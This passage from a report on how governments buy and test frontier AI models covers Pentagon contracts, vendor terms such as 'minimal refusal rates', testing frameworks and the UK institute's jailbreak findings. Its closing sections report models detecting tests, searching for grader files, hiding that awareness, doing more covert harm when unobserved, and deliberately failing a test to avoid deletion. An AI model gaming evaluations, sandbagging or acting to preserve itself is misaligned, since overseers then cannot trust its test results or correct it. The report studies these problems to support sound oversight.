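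The government said the case was about mishandling secrets, while Drake's defenders said it was punishment for criticizing Trailblazer. The charges did not concern his cooperation with the audit, and an agency has to be able to punish people who leak secrets. But that distinction would hardly reassure an employee thinking of reporting a failing program. When only a few dozen people have access to a compartment, managers can often guess who talked, even if auditors promise to leave names out of the report.

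### Three remedies and their limits

In the Montgomery case in 2003, the CIA needed a better test. Better testers would probably have made less difference at NSA, whose leaders went ahead with Trailblazer despite a test, two outside studies and an audit. Secrecy does not make failure inevitable, since NSA had also built HARVEST in secret and it worked.

The most direct remedy is to give independent testers the necessary clearances before the agency signs a large contract. The testers should include at least one expert in the technology who has no role in the program, and the vendor should have to let them run the system without vendor staff present. The agency should not pay unless it receives a copy it can test.

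Cleared testers are scarce, however, and a new clearance can take many months. Many of them also work for the agency or hope for its next contract, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. An agency can reduce the problem by having engineers without clearances run the tests that don't require secret information, such as measuring how much data fits into a television picture or trying a translation program on public broadcasts. This works less well if the difficulty lies in the secret data, as it did with the volume of traffic at NSA.

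Testers also cannot make an agency act on what they find. The outside team that studied Trailblazer in 2001 had enough access to criticize the program but no power over the contract. Its report might have had more effect if Congress had withheld part of the program's funding until NSA responded to it.

Another approach is to pay two teams to work on the same problem and compare the results. This raises the chance that at least one succeeds and gives each team a strong incentive to look for faults in the other's work, a check that compartments usually prevent. But the second team costs money, and both may fail if they share a mistaken assumption. NSA had two rival designs but missed most of the benefit because the official who would judge them had already committed the agency to one. A fair competition needs the same data for both teams and a judge whose career does not depend on either team.

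The third remedy is to publish the results later, when they can do less harm. Snyder's history of NSA's computers was secret when it was written in 1964, but the public later learned from it what NOMAD cost and how far HARVEST missed its targets. Other agencies and historians can learn from such a record even if it comes too late to stop a bad purchase.

An agency that releases its own records can black out the embarrassing parts, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a blacked-out passage protects a source or a reputation. The problem continues with frontier AI, where the US framework for testing models is unpublished and some contracts are public only with passages blacked out. A rule set in advance would help. It could, for example, require an agency to publish the original price, the final price and the result of the acceptance test five years after a contract ends, unless an official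 outside the agency agrees to a delay. Such a rule would have meant releasing Trailblazer's cost by about 2011, but the cost was still blacked out in the version of the audit released in 2016.

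## How defense agencies buy frontier AI models

The Pentagon signed its first large agreements for frontier AI models in 2025. Unlike Trailblazer, the models already existed and had millions of users, though they were still unproven for most military work. The Pentagon initially committed only about $2 million to each vendor.

Officials had studied the technology before they bought it. A Pentagon group called Task Force Lima spent almost 18 months examining generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, and in December 2024 approved wider use, with precautions. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reports that many in the Defense Department remained skeptical. In fall 2024 the Marine Corps had told its staff to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use".

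### The 2025 agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each was a fixed-amount other transaction agreement for prototypes, with a ceiling of $200 million. CDAO (2025) said it wanted the companies to help develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. The official notice, the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), lists AIQ Phase LLC where CDAO names xAI, so a search of the notice for xAI would miss the award.

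A ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend under an agreement, and it does not oblige the Pentagon to order anything. The government is committed only to the money it has obligated, which at signing was $1,999,998 for each company, or about 1% of the ceiling. Together, the four agreements had ceilings of $800 million and commitments of about $8 million.

So far, OpenAI's deal looks fairly typical of the Pentagon's big technology contracts, which often spread a large headline figure over many years and guarantee little of it. Breaking Defense had expected it to be different because the notices gave July 2026 as the estimated completion date. But HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a database of federal contracts, shows that by the end of March 2026 the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year and increased its value by one dollar. Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two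 years, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* gives an end date of July 2027. The database may lag and may not include classified work, so the companies could have received more.

Even a small commitment gives the vendor a chance at much larger orders. HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as competed, so a successful prototype could probably lead straight to production orders. The standard for success therefore matters a great deal, but it is not public.

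This form of agreement suits the vendors. The AI firms Bowne surveyed preferred contracts they could negotiate, sign quickly and change as the work progressed, and they disliked fixed requirements. This flexibility also makes it harder to tell afterwards whether a vendor delivered what it promised.

### Access through other companies

Even after an agency signs an agreement for a model, running it on a classified network requires an approved data center, staff with clearances, and a connection to the software that analysts already use. Some companies have all of this in place and sell access to other companies' models. Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks through Palantir, and its version for national security customers ran on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. In March 2026, according to SpaceWar, Claude was the only frontier model operating on the Pentagon's classified systems.

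CDAO also offered models through Ask Sage, a company whose software runs an Army workspace, and inside data platforms such as Maven Smart System. OpenAI later arranged to sell to the government through AWS, after changing its agreement with Microsoft to allow this.

Buying through an intermediary can save an agency months of security work, but the intermediary may know little about how the model was trained or where it fails. Pentagon contracting guidance from October 2026 acknowledges that buyers can generally learn more from companies closer to the model's developer (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

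### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal for its roughly three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model available. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three have clearance for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. That clearance concerns the security of the system that holds the data and does not show that the model's answers are right.

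The number of users rose quickly. James Mazol, a senior official, said about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million had used the portal. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) put the number at 1.5 million in June, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put it at almost 1.7 million in early July.

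The September figures conflict. On September 22, Mazol said that 1.7 million people had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total. Both figures cannot be right if they count the same people in the same way. Mazol may have been repeating the July number.

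Even an accurate count would be weak evidence that the models help, for much the same reason as DARPA's count of installed parallel computers. Senior officials were urging people to use the portal. Hale's article quotes the advice "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can", and describes officials boasting about using AI to write reports to Congress. The half a million frequent users are better evidence, since few people return every day to a tool that wastes their time. The Pentagon also says the portal has cut many tasks "from months to days", but it does not name the tasks or explain how it measured the time. The Pentagon could give the same job to two groups of staff, one with the portal and one without, and compare their hours and errors.

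Almost 1.7 million people had used the portal before it offered another vendor's model to compare with Gemini. The Pentagon can learn something from their experience about whether staff like having a chatbot, but very little about which one to buy.

### Agreements for classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle (Department of War, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). SpaceX had become a supplier of language models by merging with xAI. Early reports, such as *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026), counted seven companies because Oracle joined later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Pentagon left out Anthropic because it had designated the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's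 product endangers government systems. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

The eight companies sell different things. Nvidia is known mainly for its chips but also publishes models, while AWS and Oracle run data centers. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) found it unclear which products the agreements covered and noted that Reflection, founded in 2024, had not yet announced a commercial product. An agreement with Reflection may still be sensible if the Pentagon pays only after a product exists and passes a test, but the announcement gave no such terms.

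The Pentagon said that using several suppliers would prevent "AI vendor lock". Having several agreements makes it easier to switch, provided that staff can move their work from one model to another. It also requires more testing, because the results for one company's model do not apply to another's. Mazol said in September that the department would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks and to special access programs, where even fewer people have the access needed to check test results.

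### What the contract papers contain

The clearest view of the 2025 agreements comes from more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Its September 2026 article, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, shows that the Pentagon was buying much more than access to a model.

| Who provides it | What the papers provide for |
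|---|---|
| The companies | Prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and combat |
| The companies | Briefings on how their models perform and what later ones may do |
| The companies | Forecasts of the risks from coming models, and exercises to think through threats |
| The companies | Feedback on the Pentagon's own strategy for adopting AI |
| The Pentagon | Test datasets for military uses |
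| The Pentagon | Briefings on missions, threats and future plans for AI |

Sharing test datasets lets a company see how the Air Force writes maintenance records, which it needs to know to improve its model's handling of them. But a test is no longer fair if the vendor has already seen the questions. Suppose a model can correctly answer 70% of new questions on some subject. If the vendor has trained it on 200 questions from a 500-question test, and it gets all of those right, it will score (200 + 0.70 × 300) ÷ 500, or 82%. The Pentagon can avoid this by sharing some questions for development and keeping others secret for the acceptance test. The only detail in the papers is that the companies could receive such datasets, so outsiders don't know whether the Pentagon holds any back.

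The risk forecasts are harder to judge. According to the contracts, the companies have the best view of the next wave of models and can help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise". This is plausible because developers see unreleased models before outsiders do. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, objects that the companies give little evidence for their forecasts and favor risks that suit them, such as losing an arms race. A vendor that warns of a rival's rapid progress also gives the Pentagon a reason to buy its product.

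Khlaaf is right about the conflict of interest, but refusing the forecasts would be a mistake. The Pentagon could ask for specific predictions, such as whether the next model will be able to complete a certain kind of cyberattack, and check them when the model arrives. A company with a poor record would then lose influence. Advice on the Pentagon's adoption strategy is more troubling because nobody can check it that way, and the companies all gain from faster adoption.

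Later versions of the agreements added deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026, allows company engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands. The government also blacked out the entire text of a section headed "System Oversight" in that amendment. The Intercept found no such section in the documents from Google and xAI. However, the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so the missing section does not show that they accepted weaker oversight.

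Even small purchases can be hard to examine. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory paid a generative AI company just over $100,000, then released many fully redacted pages of records about the work.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

One passage in the papers caused a dispute over what OpenAI had agreed to. P00003, an amended version of OpenAI's agreement, called for work on "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", meaning that they seldom turn down a request. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded P00003 that day.

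The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes what happened when its reporters asked about the passage:

| When | Who answered | Account |
|---|---|---|
| At first | The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon | The document was the signed contract |
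| Hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI | The same lawyer | Disregard that answer, because the Pentagon needed time to investigate |
| Next | Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official | It might have been a draft, but he was not sure what it was |
| Days later | The same lawyer | It was not the final version, and the correct one would follow |
| Later still | A Pentagon spokesman | The phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI |

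OpenAI's spokesman said that the company had never agreed to the phrase, and that the Pentagon had proposed it in a draft and removed it when OpenAI objected. So neither side disputes that the Pentagon asked for such a model. The final P00003 would show what OpenAI signed on February 6, but neither side had released it when The Intercept published its article. The later agreement of February 27 has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all of its text.

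There are legitimate reasons for the request. A public chatbot will refuse to discuss how to rank airstrike targets, which is reasonable for the public but useless to a military planner. An analyst studying chemical weapons also needs answers that a company would not give to strangers. But Khlaaf reads the phrase as asking for few or no safeguards, and the wording allows that reading.

As a contract term, "minimal refusal rates" is badly written because it does not separate the refusals the Pentagon should want from those it should not. Suppose testers give two models 900 legitimate requests and 100 that the law or the contract prohibits. The first model refuses 30 legitimate requests and 95 prohibited ones, or 12.5% of the total. The second refuses nothing, so it has the lower refusal rate, but it would help with all 100 prohibited requests. A better term would set a low maximum refusal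 rate for legitimate requests and a high minimum rate for prohibited ones.

### Prices, prestige and speed

Outside defense, AI companies have offered their models to the government for almost nothing. GSA (2025), the agency that negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, announced that Anthropic would provide Claude to all three branches for $1. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Offers Claude to US Government Workers for $1* also mentions a government offer from OpenAI and reported talks with Google on similar terms. According to a purchasing guide from the reseller Carahsoft, both Anthropic's offer and the access would end after August 10, 2026.

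An agency can use a nearly free year to measure whether a model saves enough time to justify its normal price. Suppose that price is $20 a month for each of 10,000 employees, or $2.4 million a year, and an hour of an employee's time is worth $60. The subscription pays for itself if it saves each person 20 minutes a month, after subtracting the time spent checking the model's answers. An agency that doesn't measure this will have to decide whether to spend the $2.4 million after its staff have grown used to the tool, knowing only how many people use it. Anthropic's offer was a poor test of what agencies would pay, because President Trump ordered them to stop using the company's technology months before the offer ended.

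The first payments were not the vendors' main reason for signing. OpenAI had annual revenue of about $10 billion in June 2025, so even the full $200 million would have been 2% of a year's sales, and the $2 million obligated was 0.02%. The company used the award to launch "OpenAI for Government", which coordinates its public-sector work. Government contracts can also help vendors win large corporate customers, who often take them as a sign that a product is reliable, according to a news story that LexisNexis republished. A prototype agreement is weak evidence of reliability, however, because the Pentagon signs one to find out whether the model works for it.

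Officials had their own reasons to move fast. The president and the defense secretary had ordered rapid adoption, and a Pentagon official told Vincent that the department was "moving at wartime speed". CDAO had unfilled senior posts in 2025, and there were rumors that the Pentagon might cut it or merge it with other offices. Breaking Defense pointed out that managing a major contract would help the office survive. An office under that threat gains more by signing a contract quickly than by running a careful trial and then deciding not to buy.

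Agencies also have good reason to move quickly. Vendors replace their models every few months, so a two-year trial of one model would mostly produce findings about a product no longer sold. Agencies should instead design tests they can rerun quickly on each new version. Speed has drawbacks even when the models work. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, warned in September 2026 that the department lacked the computing capacity to use AI in everything, and said it should choose models of the right size for each job.

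### Any lawful use

An any-lawful-use term lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, without limits from the vendor. The May 2026 announcement uses the phrase "lawful operational use". OpenAI's February agreement allows "all lawful purposes", but the company says it also protects three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no automated high-stakes decisions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the contract.

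The quoted weapons clause is narrower than the red line. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon can change its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, but the quoted text gives a date only for the main weapons directive.

OpenAI relies more on its technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other equipment in the field, and the company says it keeps full control of its safeguards, including programs that detect prohibited uses. A cloud model would be poorly suited to guiding a drone that might lose its radio link. The cloud requirement is less of an obstacle for a weapon with a reliable connection, so preventing that use depends partly on the detection programs and OpenAI's cleared staff.

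After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on additional wording about surveillance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that they had not formally signed it as of March 3. The wording prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI says that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. The words "intentional" and "deliberate" could still allow an analyst to come across Americans' data while looking for a foreign suspect.

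Other vendors have accepted different controls. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google's classified agreement provides for changes to its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Soldiers can therefore get models that behave quite differently under contracts with nearly the same promise about lawful use.

The best argument for letting vendors limit how agencies use their models is that a developer may know where its model is unreliable, just as an aircraft maker knows how much weight a wing can carry. It may know, for example, that the model confuses ambulances with army trucks in some kinds of imagery. A second argument is that laws written before these models existed may allow things that few people would accept. Buying location data on millions of Americans, for example, is a greater threat to privacy when a model can read all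 of it than when nobody has time to.

Opponents reply that elected governments answer to voters for the use of force and companies do not. A commander also cannot stop mid-operation to ask a vendor whether a search counts as surveillance. Khlaaf, who wants stronger safeguards, is also uneasy about companies making decisions in war that are a state's responsibility. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon told a court that it "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. If so, a ban should in principle restrict the Pentagon very little, and the main difficulty would be disagreements over what the ban covers.

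Vendors' limits are also a weak protection for the public because vendors change them. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024. In June 2025 an OpenAI official said the company's policies still prohibited the development or use of weapons, but eight months later the company accepted use for "all lawful purposes". Google dropped a similar ban in 2025.

A limit based on a model's reliability is the easiest to defend, because the two sides can settle a disagreement with a test and lift the limit when the model improves. Congress should settle questions about surveillance, though a contract may be the only place to answer them until it acts. Either kind of limit works only if somebody can detect a violation. Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's models had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren,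 and he said he did not know.

### Federal buying rules

The main federal rule on buying AI is memorandum M-25-22, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It directs agencies to seek competition, avoid terms that tie them to one vendor and keep control of their data. Vendors need an agency's explicit consent to train publicly available models on its nonpublic data. But the memorandum exempts national security systems, a legal category that includes classified networks and systems critical to military or intelligence missions. The memorandum probably covers some routine office software at the Pentagon, but not the purchases where a mistake would do the most harm.

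Another rule does apply to the Pentagon. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into the answers. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma".

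On October 20, 2026, John Tenaglia, who heads Pentagon contracting policy, sent out templates for applying the order. The office that needs the model first chooses what the vendor must disclose. The request for bids then lists the documents vendors must supply, and the contract can make the requirements binding. Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department may adapt the wording to the risk of the purchase.

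An agency can test much of the requirement about truth. It could give a model 100 questions that the supplied documents do not answer and count how often it responds that the answer is missing. Neutrality is harder to test, because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be and a vendor's documents rarely show what its engineers intended. Unlike the agencies that relied on the GovAI Coalition's form, Pentagon buyers will have a binding contract to back up their questions, which should help if they also ask for test results.

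### NATO, Britain and France

In March 2025, NATO's communications agency completed its purchase of a version of Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the US military was already using to combine battlefield data. The software can also run language models. The purchase took six months from the statement of requirements, which NATO called one of the fastest in its history. NATO did not announce the price. The Pentagon's experience gave NATO some evidence that the software worked, although a headquarters serving 32 countries has different data and rules for sharing it.

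At the end of 2025, Britain's Ministry of Defence, which already used Palantir's software, gave the company a three-year agreement worth about £240 million without holding a competition. A direct award like this avoids the delay and disruption of changing suppliers, but the ministry does not find out what a rival would have offered.

France has put more emphasis on control. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a French developer, that all the services and several public research bodies can use. The ministry's AI agency oversees the work, and the models run on infrastructure under French control. A framework agreement sets terms for later orders but, like an American contract ceiling, does not commit the buyer to spend a fixed amount. Controlling the infrastructure makes it easier for the ministry to test a model on secret data and to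 keep a version that works, but this approach may leave it with fewer models to choose from. France has not applied the principle everywhere. Its domestic intelligence service renewed its contract with Palantir, an American company, in late 2025.

There is much less public evidence about how these European purchases have performed than about how the buyers arranged them. NATO took six months to sign, for example, but that speed doesn't show whether its officers now make better decisions.

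## How governments test frontier AI models

Governments have mostly tested frontier models to learn what they can do at their best and how dangerous they are, for example whether a model would help a stranger break into a computer network. An agency that buys a model also needs to know whether it does the agency's own task reliably, such as helping NATO's officers make better decisions, when ordinary staff use it every day.

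A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence of a good result on the others. Suppose a model scores 99% on a test of single facts, and a typical summary of an intelligence report contains 20 facts. If the model has the same error rate when it writes summaries, and its errors are independent, about 18% of the summaries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^20).

### Four levels of access

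How much testers can learn about a model depends on the access its vendor gives them. The deepest access includes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its responses.

| Access | What testers can do | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Ask what any customer could ask and score the answers | Assurance that the vendor has not changed the model since the test |
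| Special version | Measure what the model can do with its safeguards weakened or removed | The vendor's own failed tests |
| Internal records | Read the vendor's test results and see how fast its models are improving | Anything the vendor leaves out |
| Weights | Run the model on their own computers, keep one version unchanged and examine its inner workings | The history of how the vendor built it |

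An agency can test a model's summaries well enough through the interface its staff will use. Testers who want to know whether a model could design a weapon need more access than that interface provides, because a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked that time.

A vendor's internal records matter most when testers want to know how fast its models are changing. For example, a vendor might tell an agency that its models are improving at a steady pace, and the agency might plan its retests accordingly. An outside evaluator using only the public interface can measure how good the current model is, but can hardly check the claim about pace. With the vendor's records, the evaluator can also compare unreleased versions, and might find that the pace of progress has recently doubled. The agency's test results would then go out of date much sooner than it had planned.

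The vendor might let the evaluator publish that conclusion but black out the evidence for it, because the details would help competitors. That can be a fair reason, but readers would have to take the conclusion on trust. A defense agency, unlike the public, can offer to read the full version under a nondisclosure agreement.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims rest "entirely" on evaluations that companies run or on assessors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, since governments run their own tests, but an evaluator who wants a company's internal records usually needs the company's permission.

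### The US testing center

The main civilian testing body in the United States began as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

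NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major new models before and after their release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that those agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) outlines DualChem, a recent test that the center developed with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. For example, a method for synthesizing a protein might help make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally got about half the questions right, and the best got roughly 67%. Models often identified a question as having a possible harmful use and answered it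 anyway. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

A high score would worry an official concerned about amateurs making poisons, but encourage a military laboratory that wants help identifying them. The laboratory would still have to check every answer from a model that is wrong a third of the time. The official would also want to know how much the model adds to what an amateur could do without it, which accuracy alone cannot show. To measure that, testers would need to give the same task to two groups of amateurs, one with the model and one with only a search engine.

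In July 2026 NIST announced another platform, the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. These grades are closer to what a buyer needs if one of the areas resembles the buyer's work.

In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, which called the center's independence into question. Some coordination is reasonable, since White House officials help run the wider testing program. But the White House also wants American models to spread quickly, so a tester who finds problems with one would have reason to worry about the White House hearing first.

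### Executive Order 14409

President Trump set up that wider program on June 2, 2026. The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary process:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, using a classified benchmark of the model's ability to carry out cyber operations.
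3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

The executive order rules out using these provisions to require a license for new models. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

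A thirty-day review is short compared with the six months Los Alamos had to try the first Cray-1. But Los Alamos kept its earlier supercomputer, Stretch, for ten years. A developer may replace an AI model after four months, so a longer review would use up much of the time in which its results matter. Thirty days should be enough to run an existing benchmark, but probably not to design one for an unexpected ability.

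Developers can decline to take part in the voluntary process, and the Congressional Research Service adds that its criteria may be too narrow or its review too short. The government can still press companies, and its action against Anthropic in June gave other developers good reason to volunteer. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by imposing export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models became available again.

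Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the framework measures whether a model can be used for hacking. This is the larger limitation for a buyer, because a model's position above or below NSA's threshold doesn't show how well it would do other work, such as sorting maintenance records.

A presidential memorandum of June 5, NSPM-11, addresses reliability more directly. It directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt "are designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". But a vendor can show that it designed a system to be reliable without showing that the system is reliable for a particular agency's work.

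### What the White House did not publish

The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized the framework. It did not release the document, disclose the test metrics or say when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the order does not classify the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

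People who attended briefings described parts of the framework to Axios. It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. Testing these versions gives buyers more useful results, because a test of an early version may not apply to the released product.

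The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, so an agency will have to test them itself. It can examine an open model more thoroughly than a closed one, because it can run the model on its own network for as long as it likes.

Outsiders learned little more that year. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished. A few days later the nonprofit Protect Democracy, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, received 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce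 key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could train their models on published questions and an adversary could learn which attacks worry NSA. Those reasons don't apply to rules about who reviews a model, how the government protects it and what happens if it crosses the threshold. Publishing those rules would let outsiders judge the process without seeing the questions.

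In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticizes the order for letting NSA both set the standard and judge models by it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and do not need money from AI developers, but they depend on the Pentagon, so they would be a better check on vendors than on NSA.

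### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's government founded its AI Security Institute in 2023. By the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in cyber operations, chemistry and biology. It tests models before and after release and sends its findings to their developers so they can improve their safeguards. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work closely with the institute.

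The institute publishes much of what it learns, including some findings directly useful to buyers. Its testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still got around the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied from company to company.

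A defense ministry should therefore not assume that two models with similar abilities are equally hard to misuse. A delay of several hours also offers little protection against a hostile intelligence service, though it may discourage casual misuse by an employee. The institute's published tests do not measure whether a model can plan the ministry's supply convoys.

Most publicly known government testing still examines what models can do and how dangerous they are. The Pentagon may be testing models on particular military tasks, since its 2025 agreements allow for test datasets, but it has published little about the results.

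### Why a good result expires

When Los Alamos finished testing the Cray-1, it knew which machine it would be using the next year, but a buyer of frontier AI often doesn't know which model it will be using. The vendor may replace the model within months, and it can change the safeguards or the hidden instructions that accompany each request without changing the model's name. A new version is usually better on average, but it may be worse at the task the agency needs it for. Test results from the old version apply to the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

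The same model can also give different answers to the same request. Suppose it summarizes 100 reports once each and makes a serious mistake in five. It may always fail on those five reports, perhaps because they contain tables, or it may have a 5% chance of failing on any report. If tables cause the mistakes, the agency could send reports with tables to a human, but that would not help if the mistakes are random. Repeating the test several times on each report would show which explanation is right.

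Test questions can leak into training, which raises a model's score without improving its work. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so governments need questions that the models have never seen. The problem is real, though Scale has an interest in raising it because it builds such tests. Taylor, who founded the US testing center and now runs an AI company, nevertheless argues for public, standardized testing tools in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). He thinks the ability to check AI systems is falling behind what the systems can do.

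Agencies can resolve much of the conflict between secrecy and outside scrutiny by publishing their test methods and scoring rules while keeping the questions secret. They could also release old questions each year so that outsiders can judge how hard and relevant they were.

### Models that recognize tests

A model may also notice that it is probably being tested and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a rate of 1 to 2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 but 20.6% in some later experimental models. Some models searched the test computer for files with names like "grader.py", which might show how the test was scored.

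Later figures are higher. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so a tester who only read its answers would usually not know that it had recognized the test. Hobbhahn's figures and the institute's come from different tests and don't form a single trend, but awareness rose in both.

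Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when they added it. Tests can therefore understate how often a model misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves in 5% of cases when it does not. If it suspects a test in 80% of test cases, testers will see misbehavior in 1% of them. If it suspects a test in 96%, they will see misbehavior in only 0.2%. The rate in real use will be 5% either way if the model never suspects a test there.

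Whether real models are this misleading depends on how often they suspect a test during real work, a figure testers report less often. If a model suspects a test 96% of the time during tests and 90% of the time during real work, it should behave fairly similarly in both. If the second figure is 5%, the test results are of little use. An agency can measure the second figure from logs of its own staff's use, as long as the vendor lets it see the model's reasoning.

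Awareness of being tested can also distort measurements of ability. IAPS describes a case in which a model worked out the correct answers but submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness. If so, a reassuring result is less reliable from a very capable model than from a weak one.

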